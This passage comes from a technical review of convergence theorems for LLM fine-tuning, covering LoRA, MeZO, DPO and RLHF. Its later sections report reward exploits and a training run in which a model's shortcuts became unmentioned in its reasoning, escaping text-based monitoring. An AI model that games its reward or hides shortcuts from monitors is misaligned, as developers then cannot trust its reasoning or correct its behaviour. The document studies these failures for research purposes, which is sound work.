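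Wang, Liu and Lui (2026), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Low-Rank Adaptation*, showed that most of this slowness came from the proof. Under the same assumptions and for the same algorithm, the squared norm of A and B grows no faster than √t. The step sizes therefore add up to at least about √T, and the gradient's length falls at least as fast as T^(−1/4). Halving this bound takes 16 times as many steps, so 1,000 steps become 16,000 instead of a trillion.

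| Setting | Bound on gradient length after T steps | Steps to halve a bound reached at 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients, Mu and Klabjan | 1/√(log T) | 1 trillion |
| Exact gradients, Wang and colleagues | 1/T^(1/4) | 16,000 |
| Exact gradients, A and B bounded | 1/√T | 4,000 |
| Random batches, normalized steps with momentum | 1/T^(1/8) | 256,000 |

The result in the last row requires a modified optimizer. Wang and colleagues constructed an example in which plain stochastic gradient descent on LoRA has an infinite expected loss after every step, even though the gradient noise has finite variance. With a finite dataset, the expected loss cannot be infinite, because it is an average over finitely many possible batches, each with a finite loss. But the example shows that finite variance alone is not enough to prove convergence for ordinary LoRA training.

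Whether A and B stay bounded depends on the task. Mu and Klabjan found that the norm of A and B levelled off in an image classifier, but kept growing for 1,000 epochs in a logistic regression, even after the loss had apparently settled. When they fine-tuned TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, from large initial values, the norm grew very slowly relative to its own size, so over a run of ordinary length, training could look as fast as in the bounded case.

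All the bounds in the table are only on the size of the gradient. The gradient is zero when A and B are both zero, but the model is then identical to the pretrained one. A safety fine-tuning run that ended there would satisfy the theorem without changing the model's behaviour.

### Fine-tuning without backpropagation

Papers on fine-tuning also draw on a theorem about a method called MeZO, from Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*. MeZO saves memory by estimating the gradient without backpropagation, the usual way of computing it. At each step, it shifts all the parameters a little along a random direction z, measures the loss, shifts them the opposite way and measures the loss again. The difference gives the slope along z, and the update is approximately

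θ(next) = θ − η(∇L·z)z

MeZO's update equals a gradient step on average, but a single update points mostly in directions unrelated to the gradient. For a model with d parameters and a random Gaussian direction z, the update's expected squared length is (d + 2) times that of a gradient step. If the loss curved equally in every direction, MeZO would have to use steps about d times smaller, which would make training impractically slow when d is in the billions.

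The theorem avoids this by assuming the Hessian has a low effective rank, which is the sum of its eigenvalues divided by the largest one. Suppose one eigenvalue is 100 and a billion others are 0.0000001. The ordinary rank is about a billion, but the eigenvalues add up to 200, so the effective rank is only 2. Almost all random directions are then nearly flat, and moving along them does little harm.

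The effect on the descent argument is easy to calculate in a simplified case without random batches. Suppose a matrix with largest eigenvalue β and effective rank ρ bounds the Hessian near the current parameters. Then

expected L(next) ≤ L − η‖∇L‖² + (η²/2)β(ρ + 2)‖∇L‖²

The step size must be about ρ + 2 times smaller than for gradient descent, however many parameters the model has. If the PL condition also holds, a step size of 1/(β(ρ + 2)) reduces the excess loss by at least a fraction μ/(β(ρ + 2)) per step, on average.

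| Effective rank ρ | Steps that guarantee a thousandfold cut in expected excess loss (β = 100, μ = 0.1) |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 28,000 |
| 100 | about 700,000 |
| 7 billion | about 50 trillion |

The full theorem also allows random batches, but requires their gradient noise to vanish as the loss approaches L*. Conflicting answers to the same prompt would violate this condition, because the gradients for individual examples would not all be zero at the minimum.

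Malladi and colleagues report that MeZO performed comparably to ordinary fine-tuning on multiple tasks while using up to 12 times less memory. They attribute this performance to pre-training and well-chosen prompts. Such results would be almost impossible if the number of steps grew in proportion to the number of parameters, so they are good indirect evidence that the effective rank was low in those runs. The results are much weaker evidence for the PL condition, because a run can make fast progress and still stall at a loss above L*.

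Later papers, including one on repairing a model's safety training with a single example, reuse both of this theorem's assumptions. But the effective rank and μ can differ from run to run, so MeZO's success on the tasks it was tested on doesn't show that either assumption holds for a different fine-tuning run.

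## How often papers assume the conditions instead of testing them

Papers that propose a new fine-tuning method sometimes include a convergence theorem. The paper may measure whether the theorem's conditions hold, derive them from simpler facts about the model, cite other work in support of them, or simply assume them. The proof can be correct in every case, but the theorem is evidence about a trained model only if the conditions hold for that model.

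### Six papers compared

Six fine-tuning papers from 2025 and 2026 show the range. Four of them introduce new methods:

- Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, train on half of each batch, selected and weighted so that its gradient stays close to that of the full batch.
- Dang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *FZOO*, estimate gradients without backpropagation, as MeZO does, but take smaller steps where the loss varies more between random directions.
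- Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, limit how far each update can raise the probability of a training token.
- Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train a model to improve its worst replies instead of its average reply. The user can later choose what fraction of the worst replies should count.

The other two are the data-selection paper by Xiao and colleagues and the LoRA paper by Kim, Kim and Ryu. The sample is small and hand-picked, so its counts can't be used to estimate a rate for the field.

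| Paper | Conclusion proved | Conditions and their status | Is the analysed algorithm the one run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Gradient, and under PL also the loss, falls to a floor set by the selection error | Smoothness and PL: assumed, with citations | No. The theorem covers rescaled gradient descent, and the experiments use AdamW |
| Dang and colleagues | Small average gradient | Smoothness and limited batch noise: assumed | Partly. The theorem's step size depends on the whole run |
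| Zhu and colleagues | Small average gradient | Smoothness and bounded gradients: assumed | No. The theorem needs a fixed objective, and training keeps changing it |
| Liu, Wu and colleagues | Nearly stationary point | Smoothness along the path, bounded gradients and rewards: assumed. Weak convexity: argued from smoothness | Partly. The guarantee is for a random step, and they use the last one |
| Xiao and colleagues | Loss close to its global minimum | Zero loss is possible on all examples: assumed, with citations. PL with a varying μ: derived | No. The theorem covers a one-layer transformer |
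| Kim and colleagues | Global minimum or a recognizable bad solution | Low-rank minimizer, restricted strong convexity and restricted smoothness: measured | The theorem concerns end points, not an algorithm |

Four of the six papers assume smoothness, or a local version of it, without measuring it. Among the three papers that prove something about global minima, Tang and colleagues assume the PL condition, Xiao and colleagues derive a version of it, and Kim and colleagues estimate a related condition from random samples. Only Kim and colleagues measured the main conditions of their theorem, and they did so for one layer of a small model. None of the five theorems about a training algorithm covers exactly the procedure that produced the reported results.

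Measuring one condition does not settle the others. Shulgin's thesis tested layer-wise smoothness on several pre-training runs, but it assumed the PL condition.

Authors often call their assumptions "standard". Liu, Wu and colleagues list seven assumptions and use this word, with some qualification, for six of them. It means that other proofs make the same assumption, which is not evidence that a language model satisfies it. Some of the seven are harmless. Developers can make sure that they sample prompts independently, and the objective has a lower bound if the other assumptions hold, because they bound every term in it. But only measurements or a separate proof could show that smoothness holds along the training path.

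The seventh assumption is weak convexity, which limits how sharply a function can curve downward. Liu, Wu and colleagues argue that it follows from smoothness, but their argument treats the model's replies as fixed, even though the probability of each reply changes during training. The argument looks repairable, since the other assumptions limit how fast these probabilities can change, but the constant would be different.

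### Differences between the theorem and the training run

Some of these papers make an assumption that can be shown to fail without measuring anything. Tang and colleagues assume that the PL condition holds at every parameter setting, but they fine-tune with LoRA, which has a stationary point where both its matrices are zero. Unless the pretrained model already has the lowest possible loss, no positive μ satisfies the PL inequality there. A local PL condition could still hold along the training path, but using it would require a different theorem.

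Even if the PL condition held, the guarantee would be weak. Besides a term that shrinks with the number of steps and one that shrinks with the step size, the bound on the expected excess loss contains

5δ²/(4μ)

where δ² bounds the average squared error from replacing the full batch's gradient with that of the selected half. Tang and colleagues did measure the size of this error, which was 0.54 times the length of the batch gradient. If the batch gradient has length 1, the squared error is about 0.29, and with μ = 0.1 the term is at least 3.6. Guessing between two answers at random gives a cross-entropy loss of only 0.69. The method nevertheless worked well in the experiments. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 57.6% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, compared with 54.2% after training on the full batches.

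The smoothness assumption in Dang and colleagues' theorem fails in one of their own experiments. They trained five models directly on the F1 score, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. A tiny change in the parameters usually leaves the answer unchanged, but a slightly larger one can change a word and make the score jump, so no smoothness bound can hold for this objective. Their method still raised the average score from 29.9 to 74.4, while MeZO reached 70.5. The theorem does not cover this experiment, but the result shows that the method can work when the theorem's main condition fails.

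For smooth losses, the theorem is too weak to explain the method's speed. Suppose the spread of losses across random directions stays constant during training. The leading term in the bound on the average squared gradient is then

64√(dβΔ/T)

where d is the number of parameters, Δ the initial excess loss and T the number of steps. For a model with 350 million parameters, β = 100 and Δ = 1, reducing this term to 0.0001, which corresponds to a gradient of length 0.01, takes about 10²² steps. On a model of this size, Dang and colleagues report that their method needed 18 times fewer forward passes than MeZO. MeZO's own theorem avoids the dependence on d by assuming a low effective rank, but this one does not.

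The proof has other problems too:

- The required step size depends on the spread of losses at every step of the run, which nobody knows until the run is over.
- The proof treats the spread as fixed when averaging over the random directions, but the algorithm computes the spread from those same directions. Tang and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing their rescaling before they draw the batch.
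- Substituting the required step size into the proof leaves a factor for the size of the batch noise, which the stated bound omits.

The theorem by Zhu and colleagues differs from their training procedure in a way that affected the results. Let r be a training token's probability under the current model, divided by its probability under an older copy of the model. The method maximizes the average of

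min(r, 1.28)

over the training tokens. Once a token's probability has risen by 28%, raising it further brings no benefit. The gradient for that token therefore drops suddenly to zero at r = 1.28. The proof assumes that the logarithm of each token's probability is smooth and concludes that the objective is smooth as well, but the sudden drop rules this out.

The proof also relies on the improvements from all the steps adding up to no more than the initial distance from the optimum. This holds only if the objective stays the same. In the main experiments, Zhu and colleagues replaced the older copy with the current model every eight steps. Each replacement sets every ratio back to 1, which resets the objective no matter how well the model fits the data, so the improvements can add up without limit.

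They also tested the version closest to the theorem, which never replaced the older copy. The table shows scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and on an instruction-following test.

| Training | AIME 2024 | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3% | 73.9% |
| Older copy never replaced | 13.0% | 76.5% |
| Replaced every 8 steps | 19.4% | 73.0% |
| Replaced every 4 steps | 22.5% | 72.1% |
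| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 22.1% | 54.4% |

The version closest to the theorem learned little mathematics. The versions that did well at both mathematics and instruction-following used an objective that kept changing.

Liu, Wu and colleagues address rare but very harmful replies, which average scores can hide. They maximize the average reward of the worst fraction α of replies, so with α = 0.1, only the worst 10% count. Their convergence theorem shows that a randomly chosen training step is close to a stationary point on average, but they state that they follow common practice and use the final checkpoint instead. The guarantee also weakens as the harmful replies become rarer. Lowering the smallest α used in training from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the bound on the gradient noise about 100 times larger.

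A second theorem covers values of α between those used in training. If the model's result is within ε of the best achievable one at every trained value, then it is within

ε + 2Kh

of the best at every value in between, where h is the largest gap between neighbouring trained values and K is a constant. With a fine enough grid, the second term is small. But the theorem takes ε as given, and the convergence theorem does not bound it, because a stationary point can be far from the best achievable result. The two theorems together therefore give no limit on how bad the worst replies can be.

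### What the citations support

A citation next to an assumption often only gives the source of the definition, though readers can mistake it for evidence that the assumption is true. Tang and colleagues correctly cite Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt for the PL condition, but the cited paper does not show that language models satisfy it.

Some papers, such as *Gluon*, cite results on over-parameterized networks to argue that the condition is realistic. The theorem by Liu, Zhu and Belkin is a prominent result of this kind. Its conditions differ in several ways from the setting of fine-tuning:

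| | Theorem by Liu, Zhu and Belkin | Fine-tuning a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Squared | Usually cross-entropy |
| Starting point | Random Gaussian weights | Pretrained weights |
| Size | Very wide compared with the amount of data | Often fewer parameters than outputs to fit |
| Architecture | Feedforward, convolutional or residual | Transformer |
| Region | A ball around the starting point | Must contain the whole fine-tuning path |
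| Gradient in the inequality | Of all parameters together | Of each layer separately, in *Gluon* |

The differences in loss and size are the most serious, because either one alone makes the kernel proof fail. The architecture matters less, because the link between the kernel and the PL condition is the same for any differentiable network. The random starting point is also a smaller obstacle in principle, because someone could measure the kernel of the pretrained model instead, but this would take a lot of computation.

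Liu, Zhu and Belkin's more general argument about over-parameterized models is closer to what these papers need, but it is only a heuristic. A paper could accurately say that the PL condition holds for sufficiently wide networks trained with squared loss, and that it assumes the condition for its language model.

Xiao and colleagues make a different assumption, that some parameter setting gives zero loss on every fine-tuning example at once. They support it with citations, noting that theorists commonly assume this and that over-parameterized models are likely to satisfy it. Because cross-entropy never reaches exactly zero, their definitions allow infinite values. The assumption still fails if the dataset contains the same question with two different answers, which is quite possible in the large, low-quality datasets their method is meant for.

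Deriving the PL inequality also leaves a limit on how low the loss is guaranteed to go. The theorem guarantees only that training will reach any loss above a threshold, which depends on the model's state at the step where the guarantee starts. A developer would need to know both this threshold and μ to apply the theorem to a particular run.

### Criticisms and defences

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) criticized "mathiness", the use of mathematics to impress readers or obscure an argument instead of clarifying it. One of their examples is the paper that introduced the Adam optimizer. It included a convergence theorem for convex losses, but Adam is mainly used to train neural networks, whose losses are not convex. Reddi, Kale and Kumar later found an error in the proof and constructed a simple convex problem on which Adam does not converge.

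Adam and its variant AdamW still became very widely used. The theorem seems to have made Adam look better justified than it was, but it also seems that nobody relied on the theorem, since people adopted Adam because it worked in experiments. Both points suggest that a theorem in a methods paper is weak evidence about how a training run will turn out.

Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky measured quantities used in standard proofs and found that the updates in most of their deep-learning runs did not behave as the proofs require. Assuming the conditions without testing them would be a reasonable shortcut if they usually held, so this result strengthens the criticism.

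The best defence of assuming the conditions is that many of these theorems have a more modest purpose, which is to check that a new algorithm isn't broken. If a method fails to converge even on a smooth loss with well-behaved noise, it probably has a flaw that could also matter in practice. Two useful examples of such failures are the convex problem on which Adam fails and Wang, Liu and Lui's example in which random batches give LoRA an infinite expected loss. A proof that a method converges is less informative, because real training may not meet the favourable conditions it assumes.

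A theorem can also identify which quantity to reduce. In Tang and colleagues' bound, choosing only part of the batch does harm through a single quantity, the selection error. If they select the whole batch, the error disappears and the usual rate for gradient descent returns. This suggests that versions of the method with a smaller error should train better models. They compared seven versions on two tasks:

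| Version | Selection error relative to the batch gradient | Reasoning tasks | Question answering (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.54 | 57.6% | 0.631 |
| Faster, randomized selection | 0.57 | 57.3% | 0.627 |
| Simpler weights | 0.69 | 56.4% | 0.614 |
| No rescaling of gradients | 0.73 | 56.1% | 0.611 |
| Older similarity measure | 0.78 | 55.8% | 0.608 |
| All three simplifications | 0.85 | 55.3% | 0.602 |
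| Gradients estimated without backpropagation | 0.94 | 54.6% | 0.579 |

The order is the same in all three columns of results. Some neighbouring versions differ by less than the variation between random seeds, so the exact order may be partly luck, but the overall trend fits the theorem. The trend is useful evidence for the design of the method even if the PL condition fails or β and μ are unknown, but it gives no bound on the final loss.

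Theorems also let researchers compare algorithms under shared assumptions. Zhu and colleagues use theirs to argue that their method converges at the same rate as ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Such a comparison can be informative even if the assumptions are only roughly true, because violating them may affect both methods similarly. Their comparison is less reliable because the sudden drop in the gradient affects only the new method.

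Comparing upper bounds can also mislead because the bounds may differ only in how they were proved. This is why Mu and Klabjan's rate for LoRA is very different from Wang, Liu and Lui's. If the two bounds had been for different algorithms, a reader might have concluded that one was faster. Showing that an algorithm is slower requires a lower bound on the number of steps or an experiment.

These defences justify including a theorem in a methods paper, but not using it later as evidence about a particular model. Authors could easily make this difference clearer. Tang and colleagues set a good example by stating among their limitations that their theorem does not cover AdamW, which they used in the experiments. Authors who assume smoothness could also measure the curvature in their own runs, for example with Kalra and colleagues' critical sharpness, which takes little compute.

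## When the best-scoring solution is itself unwanted

The conditions examined so far determine whether training reaches its lowest loss. Whether developers want that outcome depends on the loss. When they fine-tune on human preferences or on a reward, the lowest loss can belong to a degenerate optimum, where the model scores well without doing what the developers intended.

### Learning from preferences

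Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three stages, which Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) describe in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*. Developers first fine-tune a model on example answers, which gives a reference model π_ref. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score R, so that the probability of people preferring answer w to answer l is σ(R(w) − R(l)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). Finally, the developers train the model π to maximize

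average R − τ · KL(π‖π_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and τ sets the price of moving. If the model could represent any distribution over answers, the maximum would be

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/τ)/Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. Solving the formula above for R gives τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. That term cancels when two rewards are compared, so developers can train the model directly on each pair with the loss

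L = −log σ(τ log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − τ log(π(l)/π_ref(l)))

(Papers usually call the coefficient β, which denotes smoothness here.)

### DPO's degenerate optima

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and people have rated one pair of them. The reference model gives each answer a probability of one third, and τ = 0.1.

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Unrated | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
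| Reference | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Mostly gives the preferred answer | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Mostly gives the unrated answer | 0.01 | 0.00000001 | 0.99 | 0.22 |

The third model has a lower loss than the second, even though it almost always gives an answer nobody rated. With a uniform reference, the loss depends only on the ratio of the two rated answers' probabilities, which is 98 for the second model and a million for the third. A model that gave the preferred answer with probability 0.999998 and each of the other two with probability 0.000001 would also have a loss of 0.22, so a low loss is compatible with good behaviour but does not imply it.

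No model reaches the lowest possible loss, which is zero. Even a loss of 0.01 requires the preferred answer to be about 10²⁰ times as likely as the rejected one. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Guo and colleagues, 2023) explains why: if people always prefer one answer to the other, DPO drives the rejected answer's probability to zero whatever the value of τ, so the KL penalty that τ is meant to control no longer restrains the model. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch and colleagues, 2024) shows that the global optima also include models that give almost no probability to any preferred answer in the training set.

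Bad optima can exist without training finding them. If each of the three answers had its own adjustable score, gradient descent would raise the preferred answer's score, lower the rejected one's and leave the unrated one's alone, so the preferred answer would end up the most likely. In a language model, however, answers share parameters, and Fisch and colleagues analyse a simple model in which this sharing causes the failure. In their model, each token has one score, and the probability of an answer depends only on how often each token occurs in it.

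For example, suppose every answer is two tokens chosen from A, B and C, and people prefer AB to AC. Both answers contain A once, so DPO can lower its loss only by raising B's score and lowering C's.

| Change in the scores of B and C | AB (preferred) | AC (rejected) | BB (unrated) | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 11% | 11% | 0.69 |
| ±1 | 16% | 2% | 44% | 0.60 |
| ±3 | 4.5% | 0.01% | 90% | 0.44 |
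| ±10 | 0.005% | almost 0 | 99.99% | 0.13 |

The preferred answer gains probability at first and then loses almost all of it to BB. Stopping training early would help in this case, but Fisch and colleagues point out that the right stopping time for two similar answers may be too early for pairs whose answers are more distinct.

In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training had moved probability from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. They also showed that training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes". The loss can fall throughout such a run, so developers could not have foreseen the problem from a proof that DPO minimizes its loss.

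### Later tests and fixes

Where the lost probability goes matters more than the fact that the preferred answer's probability fell, which is not by itself a sign of failure. *MaPPO* (2025) recounts an argument by Rafailov and colleagues that some decline is unavoidable. If answers are sampled from the reference model, the average of log(π/π_ref) is the negative of a KL divergence, so it is never positive. Any change from the reference model therefore lowers the average log-probability of such answers.

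*Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports that when the combined probability of the two rated answers falls, the lost probability moves to answers outside the training data, because all the probabilities must add up to 1. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows both rated answers becoming less likely in Pythia-410M, a small language model, while the gap between them widened and the model's most confident outputs became more likely. In an experiment in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the preferred answers became more likely, but so did an unwanted answer that had been likely before DPO began. The paper also proves that a single DPO update can cause such a shift. The failure can therefore happen, but its severity depends on the data and the starting model.

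Azar and colleagues proposed replacing DPO's loss with the squared difference between log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l)) and a target of 1/(2τ). With τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference, the target is met when the preferred answer is e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as the rejected one. Training then no longer pushes the rejected answer's probability down without limit, but the degenerate optimum remains, because the target is also met when the preferred answer has probability 0.01, the rejected one 0.000067, and a third answer the remaining 0.99.

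Adding a term that rewards a high probability for the preferred answer works better in this example. With 0.1 × (−log π(w)) added to the DPO loss, the loss stays at 0.49 for the model that mostly gives the preferred answer and rises from 0.22 to 0.68 for the one that mostly gives the unrated answer. *MaPPO* instead uses prior knowledge about the answers to reduce how strongly training lowers the probability of rejected ones. Razin and colleagues removed training pairs whose two answers had very similar internal representations in the model, which largely prevented the loss of refusals. All these changes alter which solutions score best or which ones training reaches, and a developer cannot determine from a convergence theorem which change is needed.

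### Convergence when training on a reward

In RLHF, the model generates answers and training raises the probability of those with high rewards. Policy gradient methods follow the gradient of the average reward. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proved an inequality for these methods that resembles the PL condition.

In the simplest case there is one prompt, and each answer has its own adjustable score. Let J be the average reward, J* the highest possible reward and p* the probability of the best answer. The slope of J with respect to the best answer's score is p*(J* − J), so

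‖∇J‖ ≥ p*(J* − J)

The gradient can vanish only if the model is already optimal or has almost stopped giving the best answer. Squaring both sides shows how this compares with the PL condition:

½‖∇J‖² ≥ ½(p*)²(J* − J) · (J* − J)

The expression ½(p*)²(J* − J) replaces μ. It shrinks with the square of p*, the best answer's probability, and as training nears the optimum. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a step size of 0.4, the shortfall J* − J after t steps is at most 5/(c²t), where c is the smallest value of p* during training.

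Mei and colleagues prove that c is positive, so gradient ascent with exact gradients always converges to the highest-reward answer. The table shows how long it takes to reduce the shortfall to 0.1 when there are two answers, with rewards 1 and 0. The last column gives the approximate time gradient ascent actually needs.

| Starting probability of the best answer | Steps that guarantee a shortfall of 0.1 | Steps needed |
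|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 500,000 | about 150 |
| 0.0001 | 5 billion | about 12,500 |
| 0.000001 | 50 trillion | about 1.25 million |

Language models normally give any particular long answer a small probability. A 20-token answer has a probability of about one in a million even if the model gives each token a probability of one half. Real tasks are often easier, because many answers may receive the top reward and progress on one can carry over to others through shared parameters. But when training uses random samples instead of exact gradients, the model must also generate a good answer before it can learn from it.

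In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved that the expected gradient for a prompt nearly vanishes if all the answers the model is likely to give earn about the same reward, even if a much better answer exists. In their experiments this was common and made training extremely slow. A small gradient at the end of an RLHF run may therefore mean only that the model never produced a better answer.

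### A theorem for self-improving alignment

A stronger inequality is possible if the model stays near its starting point. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a true PL condition for a method called SAIL. In SAIL, the model generates pairs of answers during training, an annotator or a reward model picks the better one, and the model learns from the pair with DPO's loss, L. SAIL maximizes J, the average of −L over pairs from the current model.

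The theorem assumes that training changes only the last layer, which makes each answer's score linear in the trained parameters, and that the features have length at most 1. If B is the largest distance the parameters may move, the PL condition holds when τB < 0.174. For τ = 0.1, B must be below 1.74, which limits the change in the relative odds of any two answers to a factor of about 32.

To cover a larger region, Wu and colleagues subtract γ · KL(π_ref‖π) from the objective. With x = τB, their proof then requires

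γ > 4(e²ˣ − log(2 + e²ˣ + e⁻²ˣ))

Extending the region to τB = 0.5 takes a γ of about 4.4, and extending it to τB = 1 takes about 20.5. In the experiments that match the theory most closely, the largest γ was 0.1, which extends the region only from 0.174 to 0.184. According to the paper, overly strong regularization can make results worse.

The constants cause further trouble:

- The proof assumes that every direction in parameter space affects the answers, and its μ is proportional to the strength of the weakest effect. Because the features have length at most 1, these strengths (the eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix) add up to at most 1. For an output layer with 131 million parameters, μ is therefore about 10⁻⁸ at best. In an ordinary output layer the weakest effect is exactly zero, since adding the same vector to every token's weights changes nothing. One could repair the proof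 by ignoring such directions, but μ would still be tiny.
- The bound on the excess loss is multiplied at each step by (β/μ)(1 − 2ημ + η²β²). Even with the best step size, this is below 1 only if β/μ is less than about 1.62. A small change to the proof gives a factor of 1 − μ²/β² instead, which always converges. With β/μ = 1,000, a thousandfold reduction would then take about 14 million steps.
- Wu and colleagues can derive a smoothness constant, but they find it too large for a meaningful rate and assume a smaller one.

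The objective J is also a questionable target. Suppose a prompt has two answers, the annotator always prefers the first, the reference model gives each a probability of one half, and τ = 0.1. J is highest when the model gives the preferred answer only about 82% of the time. If the model always gives that answer, both answers in every pair are identical, and J equals its value before training. Adding the KL penalty moves the optimum closer to 50%.

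The algorithm as written might do better than this. It differentiates the loss on a batch of sampled answers, which leaves out how the parameters affect which answers are sampled. In the example, this omitted part of the gradient holds the preferred answer at 82%. But omitting it biases the batch gradient, which the theorem assumes is unbiased.

The KL penalty helped in experiments. On a helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained with the penalty beat the dataset's preferred answers in 43% of comparisons, against 29% for SAIL without the penalty and 26% for DPO. That model was fine-tuned with LoRA, which the theorem does not cover. When Wu and colleagues trained only the last layer of an 8-billion-parameter model on a different dataset, the best version won 13% of comparisons and lost 59%. These results support the penalty as a design choice but provide little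 evidence about the theorem.

### A theorem for alignment with safety constraints

Li, Ju and Shroff prove convergence for an objective with explicit safety constraints. Their method maximizes a weighted sum of learned rewards, minus a KL penalty, while requiring the average of each learned safety score to be at least zero. Each constraint has a multiplier, or weight, that rises while the average is below zero and falls while it is above zero.

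Updating the model and the constraint weights together in the usual way can go in circles. If training maximizes xy over x while minimizing it over y, the solution is x = y = 0. But each update is at right angles to the direction of the solution, so every step ends further away. Averaging over the whole run can cancel out the circling, but developers deploy the final model, not the average. Li and colleagues therefore base each update on a prediction of the next one, which damps the circling. They prove that the final model converges to the constrained optimum at a linear rate if it can represent any distribution over answers. A parameterized model reaches only a neighbourhood of the optimum. The size of the neighbourhood is the error per step multiplied by 2/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the fraction of the distance that remains after each step. With ρ = 0.999, the multiplier is 2,000.

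The paper's toy example has two possible answers, one with a reward of 1 and a safety score of −0.7, and the other with a reward of 0 and a safety score of 0.3. The method converges to the constrained optimum, where the model gives the unsafe answer 30% of the time and the average safety score is zero. A developer who wanted the model never to give the unsafe answer would need a different constraint, such as a limit on the worst answers.

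The experiments compared the two update rules on a 7-billion-parameter model at deliberately large step sizes. The new rule gave higher helpfulness and safety scores, but these scores came from learned reward and safety models like those the method optimizes against. The higher scores are good evidence that the optimization became more stable, but much weaker evidence that people would find the answers safer.

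### Rare errors in the reward

Both theorems take the annotator or the reward model as given. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a sufficiently accurate learned reward model guarantees good results. But it also proves that for any fixed average error above zero, however small, training on the reward can produce a very bad model with some data distributions. This can happen even with a KL penalty.

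The formula for the RLHF optimum shows how the best-scoring solution can be unwanted. Suppose the reference model gives a good answer half the time and a poor answer almost half the time. One time in a million, it gives an exploit, which is an answer that the reward model scores too highly. The true reward is 1 for the good answer and 0 for the other two. The reward model scores the good and poor answers correctly but gives the exploit a 2. Its average error over the reference model's answers is only 0.000002.

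| τ | Good answer | Poor answer | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.0004% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 95.8% | 0.004% | 4.2% |
| 0.05 | 0.1% | almost 0 | 99.9% |

Defenders of RLHF can fairly cite the second row. A KL penalty moves the optimum, and with τ = 0.2 the best-scoring model is also excellent, so convergence to it would be worth having. The slow convergence of policy gradients also helps the developer, since a short run may end before it converges and before it finds an exploit that starts with a probability of one in a million.

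It is hard to choose τ without knowing which exploits exist. If the reference model gave this exploit a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.000001, a model fine-tuned with τ = 0.1 would produce it 98% of the time. A larger τ is safer against exploits, but it also preserves the reference model's existing faults, as the 27% rate of poor answers in the first row shows.

Developers can also correct the reward. If annotators recognized the exploit and the reward model learned to score it 0, the good answer would dominate even at τ = 0.05. But annotators would probably not see the exploit before training, because a sample of 10,000 answers from the reference model would have only about a 1% chance of including it. An exploit becomes common in the samples as the model learns it, so collecting new ratings during training, as SAIL does, makes annotators more likely to see it, though they must still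 be able to tell that the answer is bad.

A change to the reward can make bad behaviour harder to recognize. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while the share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An unmentioned shortcut earns the full reward and avoids the penalty, so it scores better under this objective than one the model mentions.

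Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Features of solutions associated with such shortcuts became 26% more common during the run. If these features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start (11 of them silent), there were 126 at the end (46 silent). Openly discussed shortcuts would then have fallen only from 89 to 80, but the much larger fall in shortcut-related words would have looked like a clear improvement to anyone monitoring only the text. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the decline. The run was small and was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

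Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for calculating which parts of a reinforcement learning process make a given trait more common, and tests it on several training pipelines. Developers could use such measurements to detect when a run is heading towards a degenerate optimum, while there is still time to change the reward.

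## When solutions with equal training loss behave differently

Even if the loss is well chosen and training minimizes it, many parameter settings may share the same minimum loss. These settings fit the training data equally well but can give very different outputs on other inputs. Most convergence theorems guarantee only that training reaches one of these settings, without identifying which.

### A two-parameter example

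Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from an input (x₁, x₂). It has a single training example, the input (1, 1) with target 1, so the squared loss is

L = ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)²

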